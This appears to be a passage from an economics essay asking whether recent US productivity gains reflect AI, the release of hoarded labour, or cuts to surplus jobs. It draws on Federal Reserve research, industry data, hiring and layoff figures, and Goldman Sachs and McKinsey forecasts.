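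*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026) seems to find the opposite. Huiyu Li, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, estimates that capital investment and more intensive use of staff and equipment have added 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth since 2023, nearly double their contribution from 2005 to 2022. But Li measures capital per hour worked, which can grow faster just because hours grow more slowly. If capital growth slows from 3 to 2.8 per cent a year while growth in hours slows from 1.5 to 0.2 per cent, growth in capital per hour rises from 1.5 to 2.6 per cent, even though firms are adding equipment more slowly. Capital per hour also rose at the overstaffed firm when twenty people left and the machines stayed.

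Li's figures show little sign of a technological boom. Productivity has grown 2.5 per cent a year since 2023, but total factor productivity contributed only 0.7 points of that, compared with 0.5 points from 2005 to 2022 and 2 points in the boom from 1996 to 2004.

Luck also cites the San Francisco Fed's series that corrects total factor productivity for how hard firms work their staff and equipment. The series grew by 0.07 per cent over the four quarters to the start of 2026. The San Francisco Fed has since added another quarter, and the series fell by 0.42 per cent over the four quarters to the middle of 2026.

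| Growth, per cent a year | Output per hour | Total factor productivity | The same, corrected for utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.55 | 3.52 | 2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.33 | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.08 | 0.18 | −2.13 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.20 | −0.34 | −2.19 |

These figures fit poorly with Andreessen's argument as well as with the AI optimists'. If many companies had been dismissing people who had been idle for years during those twelve months, the corrected measure should have risen, because the correction leaves in most of the gain from such dismissals. The series dates from August, so it misses the strong third quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts second-quarter growth in output per hour at 2.1 per cent, which suggests that a new estimate would be less bleak.

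Weak productivity growth can also be a sign of investment. In *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) note that total factor productivity growth has stayed close to its historical average despite the surge in AI investment, which they think fits the early phase of a J-curve. But growth would look the same at this stage if the investment never raised productivity.

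### Is this 1995 or 2009?

Luck thinks that today looks like the recovery after 2009, when falling hours raised productivity, and not like the internet boom, when output growth drove the gains from the first year. He answers the objection that AI may still be where personal computers were in the late 1980s by saying that hours were rising then. Between 1987 and 1995 output grew by about 3 per cent a year and productivity by 1.5 per cent, so hours grew by about 1.5 per cent a year.

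Luck says hours are falling, but official figures up to the third quarter of 2026 show them roughly flat. Millions of people were out of work after 2009, whereas American unemployment was 4.1 per cent in July 2026. Li notes that the rate has hardly moved since late 2024 while job growth has declined, which means the supply of workers has slowed along with demand. If fewer people are available to hire, hours can stop growing even if no company has hoarded workers or replaced them with AI.

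The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates the probability that the United States is in a period of high productivity growth. Using data up to the end of 2025, its statistical model put the probability at 57 per cent based on output per hour, and at 21 per cent based on corrected total factor productivity. With data only up to 1997, when the internet boom had begun but nobody could be sure of it, output per hour also gave the more hopeful signal, and neither measure was conclusive. Weak total factor productivity today therefore does not rule out a boom, though many slow periods must have begun with equally mixed signals.

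### The test across industries

Luck's strongest evidence is his comparison of industries, because a national shortage of workers would not by itself explain which industries cut back. Past hoarding predicted where growth in hours slowed, but his six measures of AI exposure did not. They also did not predict which industries' productivity growth had sped up by 2024.

Part of the link may be due to measurement error. If statisticians overestimated an industry's hours in 2021 and later got them right, it would appear to have been overstaffed and then cut labour, even if nobody had left. The same kind of error may have made some shrinking factories look more productive in the census records.

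Some of what Luck calls hoarding may be a small and recent version of the surplus that Andreessen describes. A slowdown of 1.3 points a year for about three years adds up to roughly 4 per cent of all hours, about the share that American factory managers had reported hoarding at the bottom of a slump. But firms hoard workers to have them when orders return, and American output had passed its pre-pandemic level by 2021. If a company kept a worker in 2020 and still did not need them in 2024, keeping them was no longer a sensible precaution, and the job had become wasted labour.

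### What later data add

Luck's industry data end in 2024, and he claims only that AI had not changed whole industries by then. Official figures for 2025 show wide differences even within the information sector. Output per hour rose by 12.9 per cent in software publishing and fell by 10.8 per cent in wired telecoms, although both industries could buy the same AI tools, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). Productivity rose in 15 of the 30 service industries in the release.

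In October 2026 economists at Goldman Sachs found that, among American industries outside manufacturing, those that rely more on AI in their daily operations had weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. Neither pattern is likely to be due to chance. Joseph Briggs, one of the bank's economists, estimated that employment in the most exposed industries had run about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months, a tiny shortfall in a country with about 160 million jobs. Hiring to build data centres and other AI projects had roughly made up for it.

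Two studies by Federal Reserve economists in 2026 still found no break from earlier trends. Soto and colleagues grouped sectors by exposure to AI and found that productivity grew faster in the most exposed sectors, but that the gap had been about the same for years. Li compared each sector's contribution to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 with that from 2006 to 2019. Among the four sectors that use AI most, professional services had increased its contribution faster than other sectors, but information, finance and education had not.

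These results are hard to reconcile with Basmajian's. He counts workers, while the Federal Reserve economists count hours, and he starts from the end of 2022. Li's method also gives small sectors little weight, so even a very fast-growing one can add little to the national total. I think something new is happening in software and a few business services, but it was too small by 2025 to explain most of the national speed-up.

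Nobody can yet say how much of it is AI replacing people, because technology companies hired heavily in the pandemic and also adopted AI early. Repeating Luck's comparison using figures for 2025 and 2026 would help.

### Weak gains outside the United States

John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times found in autumn 2026 that the rise in productivity was barely visible in Britain, Canada or continental Europe. In the United States, he saw it as largely limited to the technology sector, where it began in 2022 as interest rates rose, well before today's AI agents.

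Companies in London and Toronto can buy the same AI as companies in Chicago, so access to AI alone cannot explain why only the United States sped up. American firms may be using it more or changing more of their work to suit it. They also make most of it, and their sales of AI and computing power abroad count as American output.

The comparison also counts against the idea that AI is exposing wasted jobs everywhere. There is no reason to think that British or French offices are free of useless work, so if installing AI were enough to reveal it, productivity should have risen there too. Stronger job protection could delay dismissals in France, but it does not easily explain the lack of a productivity rise in Britain or Canada. Global growth has not risen either. Hanania, citing the World Bank, notes that the world economy grew by 3.2 per cent a year in the 2010s and by 2.9 per cent a year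 from 2023 to 2025.

### Few layoffs and little hiring

American employers are laying off very few people. Lichtenberg reports that they laid off 1.6 million in September 2026, or 1 per cent of those on their payrolls. In early November the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit was 195,000 a week, the lowest on record.

The smallest surplus that fits Andreessen's remarks is 11% of private-sector workers, or about 15 million people. Dismissing them over two years would have added more than 600,000 layoffs a month, an increase of well over a third. Layoffs have not risen by anything close to that. But companies can also shrink by not replacing people who leave, which would show up as weak hiring.

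Hiring is weak. Employers made 5.4 million hires in September, equal to 3.4 per cent of payrolls. Total employment grew by an average of 63,000 a month in the third quarter and then fell in November (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*), though economists dismissed the fall as a blip.

The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. That trend gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that "the missing workers aren't being laid off". Employers never hired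 them, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026).

The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap. If the earlier path rises by 1 per cent a year, it stood at about 32.3 million in April 2023, when actual employment was about 32.6 million. Undoing the hiring spree would only bring employment back down to the path, so something else must have pushed it 1.5 million below.

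If companies were adding useless office jobs between 2005 and 2019, as Graeber believed, a trend line based on those years assumes they would have kept adding them. Some of the jobs missing from that trend would then be ones nobody needed. These cannot be told apart in the figures from useful jobs that AI has made unnecessary, because in both cases the job is never created.

In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. The drop is modest, but it suggests that AI has played a part and agrees with the payroll records of young workers. However, the newest figures show that job openings rose to 4.6 per cent in October, the highest rate since May 2024, and Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that finance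 and professional services led the increase. Employers would be unlikely to advertise for more of these workers if they had concluded that AI made such staff unnecessary, although the hiring rate had not yet changed.

### Forecasts for the coming decade

Goldman Sachs expects the labour market to stay calm for about one more year. Its outlook for 2027 assumes 2.4 per cent growth, no recession, few layoffs and little hiring, with larger job losses in later years. Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers, or about 14 million people, over the whole "AI transition", which has no fixed end date. His timing depends on AI following the pattern of earlier automation, when American firms cut routine jobs mostly during downturns. Other rich countries did not have the slow recoveries that accompanied those cuts, so the forecast may not apply there.

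*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consulting firm McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, estimates that about 11 million Americans in shrinking occupations may have to change occupation by 2035. The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how much it changes their demand for labour. The report also says that the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. Eleven million over a decade is 1.1 million a year, about as many people as American employers now lay off every three weeks. But changing occupation is harder than finding another job of the same kind, and only about one in seven of these workers could do it with little or no retraining.

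McKinsey predicts reorganisation for most people. More than 70 per cent of workers could need some "reinvention", because new tasks may take up over 15 per cent of their time. The jobs it expects to shrink are mostly low-paid ones in office support, sales and transport, while it expects management, among other fields, to grow. If companies were full of unnecessary managers and AI exposed them, management should shrink instead.

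Andreessen's lowest estimate of surplus workers, 15 million, is about the same as Goldman's highest estimate of how many AI will displace. If he were right and companies acted on it, both Goldman's and McKinsey's forecasts would be far too low, since neither adds workers whom employers could already do without. McKinsey defines automation as using technology for activities that would otherwise require human effort. That definition includes writing a weekly report that nobody reads, so McKinsey's forecast would not distinguish the analyst who writes it from one whose report the company uses to decide what to stock.

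In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office included gains from AI in its productivity forecast for the first time. It estimates that a change of 0.1 percentage points a year in productivity growth, sustained for a decade, moves the total federal deficit by about $300 billion. Luck calculates that the government will have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more than planned if productivity growth loses the part of its recent speed-up that came from slower growth in hours, roughly 0.7 points a year. That loss would follow whether companies had been releasing workers they hoarded in the pandemic or cutting jobs that had been useless for decades, because dismissing surplus workers gives productivity growth only a one-time boost.
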